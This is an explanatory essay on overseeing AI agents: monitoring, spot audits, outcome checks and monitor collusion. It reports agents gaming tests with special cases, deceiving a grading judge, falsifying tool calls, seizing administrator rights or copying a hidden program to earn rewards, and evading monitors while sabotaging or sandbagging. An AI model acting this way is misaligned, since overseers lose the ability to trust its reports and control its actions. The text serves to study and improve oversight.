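OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage. These results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. The company found no sign that Astra hides secret messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model has to write down more of its thinking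 on harder tasks.

Astra's looped transformer has caused a separate worry. It passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before producing each token, so more of the model's work can happen without appearing as text. Forkast links this design to Astra's less readable reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more cautious about Astra itself. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

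OpenAI argues that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. This figure alone doesn't show that Astra committed fewer violations. If Sol committed 100 violations and the monitor caught 80, Astra could get 40 flags by committing 50 violations with the same detection rate, or by committing 100 and revealing only 40. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra more likely to respect security boundaries, which makes it more likely that Astra did commit fewer violations. Counting violations from the logs of the machines that ran the tasks would give better evidence, because the count would not depend on how much of its reasoning each model wrote down.

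## Spot audits by people

Monitors can read every run, but people still have to judge the flags, and they review the runs a monitor clears only if they choose to. A spot audit is a close reading of a sample of runs. For example, an engineer at the online shop might pick twenty of the agent's runs from last month, read each transcript alongside the gateway's log, and rerun the original tests.

Audits have two purposes, discovery and deterrence. Discovery means finding past violations and estimating how common they are. Deterrence means making violations rarer because potential violators expect an audit. A secret audit can discover as much as an announced one, but only an announced audit can deter violations, and it can do so before the auditors begin.

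### How many runs to read

If a share f of all runs contain a violation, and an auditor examines n runs chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Each run has a 1 − f chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table gives the results for three sample sizes.

| Runs with a violation | 100 audits | 1,000 audits | 3,000 audits |
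|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| A single run in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every violation. Missing half of them has the same effect as halving f. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, 1,000 audits by such an auditor have a 39% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 6,000 audits.

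A clean sample also can't rule out a low rate of violations. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a rule of thumb for work that AI models draft: to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, an auditor needs about 3/q audits, all clean. By the same rule, an agent with 1,000 clean audits could still have a violation rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad runs in a million.

Random audits are good at finding widespread problems but bad at finding rare ones. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. If the total was 40,000, for example, 3% of the runs involved the board, and 100 random audits would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In its first search, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

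### Choosing where to look

Auditors can find more violations by starting with the runs that look most suspicious. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs contain violations, and a monitor flags 10,000 runs that include 800 of the bad ones. If auditors examine 1,000 of the flagged runs at random, they will find about 80 with violations, compared with about one if they draw 1,000 at random from the full million.

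But the other 200 violations are in runs that nobody will read, and the overseer cannot tell whether the number is 200 or 20,000. Auditors who see only flagged runs can correct the monitor's false alarms but never learn what it misses. If they moved 200 of the 1,000 audits to unflagged runs, they would find about 16 fewer violations in the flagged runs, down from 80. But if the monitor could not recognise rewritten tests, and 1% of the unflagged runs contained them, those 200 audits would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. They would have only a 4% chance of finding any of the 200 scattered violations in the example, so a small random sample can reveal a large gap in the monitor's coverage but probably not a small one.

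Random draws are also harder to evade, because there is no rule to learn. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that models respond to such rules. Language models played repeated games in which they reported the factors behind a result, and they reported more of the real factors as zero under a rule called proportional auditing. The effect was clearer in the two strongest models when the games were longer. The paper presents these results only as evidence of the effect's direction.

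A random sample covers only the list the auditor draws it from. Anthropic's first search left out the batch of transcripts that contained the January incident, and random draws from the same collection would have missed the incident too. Auditors should compare the list with a count from another source, such as the system that launches the runs.

### The village roads experiment

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested deterrence in 608 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, under a national programme funded through a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by overstating quantities on receipts or charging the project for work that villagers did for free.

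The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their projects and present its findings at a public meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance of an audit.

Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the villages' accounts or the government's auditors. After construction, his engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in each road and measured the layers of material. They combined these measurements with the road's length and width to estimate how much material the village had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of the road with the cost the village had reported.

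Some material is lost even in honest construction, for example when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, the team built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material and measured them the same way. Villagers did not hear about the engineers' survey until the surveyors arrived.

Missing spending was 27.7% in the villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in those certain to be audited, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Most of Olken's other estimates of this difference were between 7.6 and 9.1 points, but one was 4.8 and not statistically significant.

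The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall. The auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after the engineers had finished measuring, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. So corrections ordered by auditors can't explain much of the fall.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and few would have supported a prosecution. Only about 6% of the money went missing where the village head faced an election within two years, which suggests that audits deter more when their findings have consequences. Project officials facing audits also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

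Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, but they did not reduce missing materials, which cost everyone a little. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given them mainly to people who supported the project.

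Much like the workers, a company harmed by an agent has a strong reason to notice its own losses but little reason to look for anyone else's, so an overseer can't rely on complaints alone.

The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that an audit chance of 25% or 50% might bring most of the benefit for less money, but he did not test this. His results are therefore evidence that audits work when they are likely and their findings are public, but much weaker evidence that rare audits work. If a developer audits 1,000 of a million runs, each run has a 0.1% chance of being audited. That is far below the 4% chance in the comparison villages, where more than a quarter of the money went missing.

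### Can an audit deter an agent?

An agent knows about audits only from its training or from what it reads during a run, and it usually has no job or reputation to lose when the run ends, unlike a village head who can remember a letter from the auditors and worry about the next election. Developers could still use audits to influence agents by telling them that someone may review their work, or by penalising the violations that auditors find so that training makes later versions less likely to repeat them. Penalties may also teach a model to hide its violations.

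Some evidence suggests that simply telling an agent works. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The model cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, each time by writing a special case to satisfy the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's instructions and repeated the tasks.

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
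|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The model did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. Since the plain rule had the largest effect, the notices may have worked partly by reminding the model what its user wanted. But the sentence about recording contains no instruction, and it worked as well as the promise of a human reviewer. In another test, Ghosh offered the model a command line that he falsely described as unrecorded, and the model didn't use it in any of the four remaining cases of cheating. Four cases are too few to show that misconduct won't move somewhere less visible.

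Other experiments give reason for caution. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions simply stated the requirement, ten models always obeyed it and the other two usually did.

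The researchers then added that enforcement was by random audit, that the company was unlikely to be caught, and that the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule would save the same amount, so the company would gain unless it was caught. Seven models obeyed less often, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. The experiment added the low audit risk and the small fine together, so it can't separate their effects. It suggests that a developer should not tell an agent that audits are rare.

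*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents someone would monitor them only slightly reduced collusion in market decisions. In one condition, agents colluded significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored.

An audit notice can also encourage agents to report problems. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sharing a chat posted about their own tasks twice as often when told that a human auditor reviewed it. Most of these posts pointed out a contradictory test, and several addressed "the team lead". Cheating fell slightly, though this was an exploratory result. The agents may have treated the auditor as someone who could help.

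The July attack is the most worrying case, because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and cheated anyway. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents warned newcomers not to look at a flag obtained by cheating, so that the newcomers' transcripts would stay clean.

On this evidence, a notice of review is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add and can greatly reduce casual cheating. Developers should test the exact wording on the model they plan to use and accompany the notice with a plain statement of what is forbidden. They should not rely on the notice to restrain an agent that is already working hard to deceive its reviewers.

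### What a person can read

At 50 hours per million-token transcript, one person working full time would need about 75 years to read 3,000 transcripts. Spot auditors therefore have to choose which parts of each long run to read, as well as which runs to audit.

Wijk and colleagues also struggled to understand the agents' messages to one another, which were strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without a lot of context. They took the word "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They tried to check their AI analysts' work by hand, but the analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. So the researchers had to rely heavily on the analysts, and they are less confident about this attack than about simpler incidents that people can investigate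 themselves.

In ordinary software work, the amount of material to review can grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. By the end, about 90% of the changes were labeled as written by AI.

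| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people can closely read only a fairly fixed amount, and that they mostly approve extra work quickly. Some of those approvals may have come after careful reading, but the records can't show which.

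The lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need repair soon afterward. He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects and that the company may have used AI for safer changes. The measures would also miss most of the misconduct that an agent's overseer worries about, since a program that works well can still send customers' addresses to a stranger.

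Reading everything is not always worth the cost, even when it is possible. Lijo models a person who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise total working time, including the time others later spend on missed errors. In his model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

q† = κ / (c − R),

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, c is the cost of missing it, and R is the cost of repairing it once found. If it takes 50 hours to find a violation in a long transcript, and one run in 1,000 contains one, a missed violation must cost more than about 50,000 hours of work to justify reading every run. A serious intrusion might cost that much, but a badly edited test would not. The calculation also needs the violation rate, which the overseer can learn only by auditing a sample.

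After long periods without a finding, auditors may also start to expect clean runs and check less carefully. Lijo's model predicts this, and he tested it on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo says the experiment is not direct evidence about people. A developer could measure the effect on its own auditors by mixing runs with known violations into their samples, which would also show what share of violations they catch.

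Auditors can save time by asking the agent what it did. In Ghosh's first large study, three Claude models produced 55 cheats and admitted the special case every time when asked for a final report. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. An answer that admits nothing doesn't prove the agent followed the rules, but auditors can use an admission to decide where to look. Okamoto and colleagues also found that their models mentioned the rule they were breaking in the stated reasoning for 96% of more than 6,000 violations.

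### Auditors from outside the developer

A developer's own staff may hesitate to report findings that would delay a product or embarrass a colleague. Outside auditors have less reason to protect the developer, but they need its permission to see the records. The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 illustrate this dependence.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice in August, for six days in all, after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free credits to run the AI analysts. The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI research staff in some depth.

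OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked to add one of them, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned remedies.

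OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of their work and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They say at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important. This protection is valuable because readers can at least see where information is missing.

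METR depends on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

In late July, METR had described a fuller kind of investigation, which could take weeks or months according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares the access that investigation would need with the access the researchers had at OpenAI.

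| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, some incomplete; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreement |

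OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody could then test whether the model would behave the same way in a slightly different situation. The investigators could describe what the agents did and thought in July, but they could not establish how training had produced that behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent it.

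More permanent arrangements may follow. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An evaluator already based at a developer could start work on the day of an incident, without first negotiating two days of access.

How much such auditors can prove will depend heavily on who chooses the runs they read. The sampling formula applies only to random draws. If a developer selects 1,000 runs and the auditor finds nothing wrong with them, the auditor still knows little about the rest of the million. An auditor can make a claim about all the runs if they draw a random sample from a complete list and are allowed to report publicly when the developer withholds a run.

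## Checking outcomes instead of accounts

Monitors and auditors mostly work from records of what an agent did. An overseer can also look directly at what changed. Outcome verification means comparing the resulting state of the world with what the agent claimed, or with what someone asked it to achieve. If the shop's agent rewrote the tests and truthfully reported that they passed, the result would match its claim but not the request.

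### Forms of outcome verification

The simplest outcome check inspects the final state of a system. For example, a program can search an airline's database for the flight an agent says it booked. This is easy enough to do after every run, but it covers only the places the program looks. If the agent also cancelled another passenger's booking, a search for the new one won't detect that.

Software developers can run tests that the agent has not seen and can't reach. The agent can't rewrite these tests, and it will struggle to write special cases for inputs it doesn't know. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real programming problems, uses tests of this kind. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives a project's code from before a fault was fixed, along with a description of the fault, and writes a patch. The evaluators apply the patch, then run tests that failed before the fix and should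 now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

A third method is to have another person or model repeat the work from the same materials and compare answers. This suits calculations such as a quarterly tax bill, but it can take as much effort as the original job. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between the agent and an accountant.

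People can check some results physically. If an agent reports that 500 boxes have arrived, warehouse staff can count them, much as Olken's engineers dug into village roads to measure the gravel. A count does not depend on any computer the agent could reach, but it is slow.

Finally, the overseer can check with the other party to a transaction. The shop, for example, can ask a supplier whether the money arrived. It should use contact details it already had, because an agent asked for the address could give one it controls and answer the question itself.

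### Two hundred invoices

Suppose the shop asks an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices, and the agent reports that it has paid them all. Its transcript contains 200 payment orders, each followed by the reply "accepted". The finance manager downloads the bank's records herself and matches them to the invoices by number, amount and account.

| What the bank's records contain | Invoices | Completed payments |
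|---|---|---|
| One payment of the right amount to the supplier's usual account | 194 | 194 |
| One payment of the right amount to an account the shop has never used | 2 | 2 |
| Two identical payments | 1 | 2 |
| A payment order that the bank later rejected | 2 | 0 |
| No payment order | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 198 |

The bank did receive 200 orders, but the agent had sent one twice and left out another. "Accepted" meant only that an order had arrived. The agent may have reported what it saw in good faith, but three suppliers have received nothing and one has received too much.

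The manager needed to match each invoice separately. If she had compared only the totals, a double payment of £900 would have hidden a missing payment of £900.

The bank's records show that two payments went to unfamiliar accounts, but not why. The suppliers may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the agent false account details, and the manager has to telephone the suppliers to find out. The records also don't show whether the shop received the goods. If all 200 invoices had been forged, an agent that paid them carefully would still have produced a perfect match.

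### The argument from results

The usual case for outcome verification is that results cannot be talked away. An agent can write a persuasive account of its work, and a monitor or a tired auditor may believe it, but a supplier either has the money or doesn't. For an overseer to judge an agent by results alone, four things have to be true:

- the outcome is measurable
- someone measures it soon enough
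- the agent cannot stage it
- a good result implies acceptable conduct

Invoice payments are relatively easy to check because the bank records each one, rejects bad ones within days, and keeps its records where the agent probably can't alter them. Most of the work that developers want agents to do is harder to check.

### What a passing test measures

Code either passes a test or fails it, but the people who maintain a software project also care whether the next programmer will be able to read and change the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgement. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get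 rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

On these figures, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of problems would produce acceptable work on only about 30%. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, they also could not revise their work after comments. METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on their ability.

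Research is harder to measure than programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

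The agents completed all the engineering without human help, so a check for working code would have passed both. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected them. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and had mostly responded by adding caveats.

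Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding produced similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues describe both original papers as unambiguously poor.

These graders could judge the work because they had spent months on the same question, and few overseers have access to such people. Anonymous peer review is easier to arrange but much less consistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

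### Results that arrive late

A fault in a code change can take months to appear, long after the project has decided whether to accept the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Gousios and colleagues that projects decide on most pull requests within a day. It also cites evidence from 1,210 merged bug fixes that a merge is a poor guide to the code's quality afterwards.

Early decisions also reflect both the agent's work and other people's. According to the same paper, Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers merged most pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that a person had first revised nearly half of those merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from 717 pull requests by agents, inspected by hand, that the final decision alone is not enough to assess the agent.

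Rejections can be just as misleading. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examines 600 rejected pull requests and finds that the most common reason was that reviewers had abandoned them. Others duplicated existing work or added a feature the maintainers did not want. An overseer who counted every rejection as a failure would blame the agent for the reviewers' lack of time.

Waiting gives a better measurement, but it also gives the agent more time to repeat a fault. Waiting is useless for some violations, such as sending customers' addresses to a stranger, because the shop gains nothing by finding out three months later.

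### ExploitGym's flags

ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, had a carefully designed outcome check. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) placed each flag where an agent should be able to read it only by running code with privileges it is not supposed to have, so they took a correct flag as evidence that the agent had broken in.

To count as a success, an agent had to capture the flag by exploiting one particular flaw. The researchers therefore used a second scoring stage, in which another AI agent reads the transcript and judges whether the first one used that flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. In most of the rejected cases that the researchers examined, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby and broken in through that instead.

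The judges appear accurate on ordinary transcripts. Wang and colleagues compared two of them with human experts on 58 transcripts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

In July 2026 a correct flag was even weaker evidence, because agents had derived flags without exploiting anything. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no judge, so an agent could have passed by submitting such a flag. The agents expected a judge because they had read the ExploitGym paper. Wijk and colleagues did not establish what the agents eventually submitted, so the number of false passes, if any, is not public.

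Some agents also tried to fake a legitimate success by building altered versions of their target programs that were vulnerable in the intended way, then trying to get the test to load those instead. The investigators never saw an attempt succeed. If one had, a judge might have read an accurate transcript of an agent exploiting the intended flaw in a program that the agents had rigged.

Many of these agents had no honest way to pass. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. They were only 22% of the test, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

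Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That is roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above OpenAI's 198. The estimate may be too high, but a task that is impossible in the intended way can also have a correct answer on record, because an agent can capture the flag through a different flaw.

Testers sometimes set impossible tasks, as Ghosh did with his faulty programming tests, so that any pass proves cheating even without the transcript. But the tester has to be certain the task is impossible, which is difficult with security flaws because a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

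When a task is accidentally impossible, an agent can be encouraged to look for forbidden ways to complete it. On 8 May, an agent in training at OpenAI had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online, but it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get online by attacking the package store.

OpenAI could have prevented agents from deriving flags by choosing each run's flag at random and keeping it off any machine that could help an agent predict it. But it would still have needed a judge to catch agents that used the wrong flaw. The judge relies on the transcript, in which agents had learned to falsify tool calls, so the outcome check would have depended on the same record it was meant to replace.

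### Good results by unacceptable means

An agent can also reach a genuine result in a way nobody would have allowed. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The post then met the task's requirements exactly, and the agent received a reward.

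Another agent had to recreate a program by sending inputs to a hidden original and studying the outputs. It found a way into the environment that held the original and copied the program. The copy matched perfectly, so this agent received a reward too. Such rewards make a model more likely to behave the same way again. In one of the training runs behind its research model, OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on.

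The bank's records have the same limitation. If the agent had paid the invoices with a manager's password that it found in an old email, the records would still show that all 200 suppliers were paid correctly, but not how the agent got access.

Stricter rules about methods can exclude unexpected methods that are sometimes better. OpenAI points out that finding a hidden shortcut can be what a user wants, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between acceptable and forbidden methods in training. An overseer has to decide which methods to forbid, and then needs evidence of which method the agent used.

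### Could better tests replace the logs?

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators must study what an agent received, did and produced, as well as its benchmark score. A company that adopts an agent based on its score assumes that the score reflects real ability, that the ability carries over to the company's own work, and that the agent will do the work safely. Any of these assumptions can be false without affecting the score. For example, the agent may have found the answers online or done something dangerous on the way to a correct answer.

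Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents deal with simulated customers and have to follow an airline's policies. The researchers examined logs from 13 models and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. These faults had lowered the agents' scores. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five of its attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

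The logs also showed differences between models that would matter to an airline choosing one but were not visible in the scores. In some of the remaining tasks, customers pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar overall scores.

One reply is that the solution is better outcome tests, and that nobody would have needed the logs if the designers had corrected the 25 tasks and scored resistance to persuasion separately. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt it works in practice, because agents find shortcuts that designers do not foresee, and longer tasks give them more opportunities to do so.

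ExploitGym supports their view. Its designers foresaw that agents would use the wrong flaw and added a judge, but the agents in July then looked for ways to deceive the judge. The airline case partly supports the reply, because the log analysis identified faults that designers can now fix. Logs are useful in this way even to someone who cares only about outcomes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also uses them for quality control, checking whether a set of 40 hacking tasks had worked as intended.

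A more basic objection is that "a win is a win", so evaluators shouldn't dictate the methods of an agent that has shown ability by succeeding in an unexpected way. Kirgis and colleagues answer that an evaluation is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a trick that works in one sandbox may fail or do damage in another. This is a good answer for benchmarks, but it is less complete for an agent already at work, whose owner may just want the invoices paid. The stronger reason to check that agent's methods is that using a stolen password is wrong even when every supplier gets the right amount.

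Critics also object that AI models have to read most of the logs, which is expensive and introduces errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that an evaluator can learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra test runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes in analysing the July transcripts are a reason to have people check the models' readings.

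How far better tests can replace logs depends on the job. The shop could check that, during its invoice run, the agent pays only approved accounts, pays no invoice twice, and creates no new users. These checks would catch most of the likely problems, but they would miss any that nobody had thought of. No test of the final answer could distinguish an agent that considered deceiving its evaluators and then answered honestly from one that never considered it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 thought about underperforming on a test before answering honestly.

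Their argument also depends on the logs being accurate, and an agent that would use a stolen password might also falsify its transcript. The finance manager would do better to ask the bank for its sign-in records. If they show a sign-in from the agent's machine with her colleague's password, she has evidence of how the agent made the payments without relying on what the agent reported.

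## Collusion between a monitor and the agent it monitors

The finance manager can rely on the bank's sign-in records partly because the bank gains nothing by protecting the agent. A monitor model may be less neutral. Collusion occurs when a monitor withholds or distorts a report to favour the agent it monitors, whether or not the two communicate. It could do more damage than ordinary mistakes because the monitor would fail to report accurately on the runs the overseer most needs to know about.

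### Error, leniency and collusion

Suppose the shop's agent uploads customers' addresses to an outside account and the monitor reports no problem. The monitor may have mistaken the upload for a backup. It may have been unintentionally lenient, as models often are when an action appears in the conversation as their own. Or it may have understood what the agent was doing and chosen not to report it because a report would have stopped the agent. Only the last case is collusion, but the overseer receives the same clean report in all three.

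The practical test for collusion is whether a monitor's report depends on how that report would affect the agent. An overseer can apply it without settling whether a model can intend anything in the human sense. A developer could give a monitor the same 100 known violations under different conditions and count the misses under each. The table shows invented results for three monitors.

| Monitor | New conversation, no consequences | Monitor's own conversation, no consequences | New conversation, a flag shuts the agent down |
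|---|---|---|---|
| Makes honest errors | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lenient without intent | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Colludes | 20 | 20 | 50 |

A cautious monitor might also miss more violations in the last column, since it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before raising a flag with serious effects. The developer could check this by repeating the test with an equally serious consequence that doesn't fall on a model, such as closing the shop's website for a day. A cautious monitor should miss about as many violations in both tests, while one that protects agents should miss more when the consequence falls on an agent. The results mean little if the monitor can tell a test from real work.

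A monitor and an agent must exchange messages to agree to collude. The agent might ask for silence in a file that the monitor will read, or the two might settle on a signal beforehand. Each then has to trust the other to keep the agreement, and the messages may survive as evidence. A monitor can also protect the agent without any communication if it can work out what would help the agent and prefers to do it. Similarly, two police officers can leave the same blow out of their separate reports without discussing it. Cutting every connection between monitor and agent would prevent an agreement but not this tacit protection.

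*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what he found from one who accepts payment to stop looking. When a monitor searches long records with tools, these two kinds of collusion are detected differently. If the monitor never opened the network gateway's log, an overseer can see that from its tool calls and ask why. If it opened the log and misreported the contents, someone has to read the log again to find out.

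### The price of silence

Economists have studied this kind of collusion among people since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; revised for a journal in 1986) describes a three-level hierarchy: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In the paper's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults.

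Without secret payments, the principal can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. If secret payments are possible, however, a worker who loses money for each reported fault will pay the engineer to report fewer, and an engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by agreeing. Tirole shows that in the extreme case, where the principal can observe only that the parts have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would do better without an engineer.

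The principal can respond by paying for bad news. Let S be the agent's stake, meaning what it would lose if the supervisor reported a violation. Let k be the share of a bribe's value that actually benefits the supervisor. The rest disappears in the cost of hiding the payment, or because the agent has to pay in favours that are worth less than cash. The agent cannot profitably buy silence if the reward for reporting, w, satisfies

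w ≥ k × S.

Suppose the agent would lose 100 if reported, and the supervisor gets 60% of the value of any bribe. The reward for reporting then has to be at least 60, because the agent would have to hand over the full 100 just to match it. If the principal offers only 50, a bribe of 90 would be worth 54 to the supervisor and leave the agent 10 better off than a report would. Any bribe between about 84 and 100 would leave both better off.

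The share k comes from a later form of the theory. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the version that takes the cost of bribery as given to Tirole (1992), and explains that cost by the supervisor's dislike of risk. A supervisor who is rewarded only when there is something to report will want compensation for the uncertain income. The principal therefore has to balance preventing bribery against protecting the supervisor from bad luck.

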